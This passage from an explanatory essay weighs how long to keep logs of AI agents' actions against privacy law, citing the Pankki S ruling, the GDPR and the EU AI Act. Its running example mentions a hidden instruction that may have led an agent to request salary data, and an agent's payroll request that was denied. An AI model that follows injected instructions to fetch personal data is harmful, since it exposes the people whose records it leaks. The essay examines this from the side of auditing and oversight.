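The people described in a log may also want to see it. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority, which is difficult if they can't see what it did. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer was entitled to the dates and purposes of employees' consultations of his data, but not normally to the employees' names. HHS had proposed an access report that would include names but not purposes, although some commenters feared for the privacy and safety of staff.

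Neither approach works well for an agent. The colleague would learn little from a report that "svc-agents" had read her salary, or from one that gave the purpose as "find background material".

### How much to keep

Investigators want complete content because they can't predict which details will matter. Metadata alone can't show, for example, whether Dana or a hidden instruction prompted the payroll request. Complete content can also clear people. If the colleague suspected Dana, the transcript could show that she had never asked about pay and that the agent had never told her.

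The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Each extra copy in a log can be stolen, and a customer's record may remain in hundreds of old transcripts after it is deleted from the database. An employer might also use the log for other purposes, such as measuring how fast employees work.

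Investigators can cite the GDPR too. It requires a company to be able to demonstrate compliance and to notify the authorities of serious leaks, including the approximate number of people affected where possible. A company that can't tell whether its agent received three salaries or 200 will struggle to give that number. The dispute is therefore mostly about which data it is necessary to keep. A company that wants to keep full content has to show that it couldn't answer the questions it expects to face with a smaller log. If it keeps only metadata, it should know which questions it won't be able to answer.

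datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. The minimum applies to whatever the system automatically logs, but Article 12 leaves the amount of content mostly open. Article 26(6) allows exceptions, particularly under data protection law, so a deployer might argue for deleting personal details sooner. It would be safer for the provider to keep unnecessary details out of the log, because there would then be no duty to retain them.

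A company can also keep different parts of a log for different periods. Dana's company might keep metadata and keyed hashes for two years and encrypted content for 90 days, and suspend deletion for any session with a complaint, an alert or a denial. The payroll denial would then preserve Dana's transcript. Ninety days would also have been enough for OpenAI to find the Medicare intrusion, which it documented within 55 days. With a 30-day limit, the transcript might have been deleted first. The AI Act would normally require more than 90 days for a high-risk system whose own log included the content. If an agent leaked a salary without triggering a denial or an alert, and nobody complained for seven months, the company would have only the metadata and hashes left.
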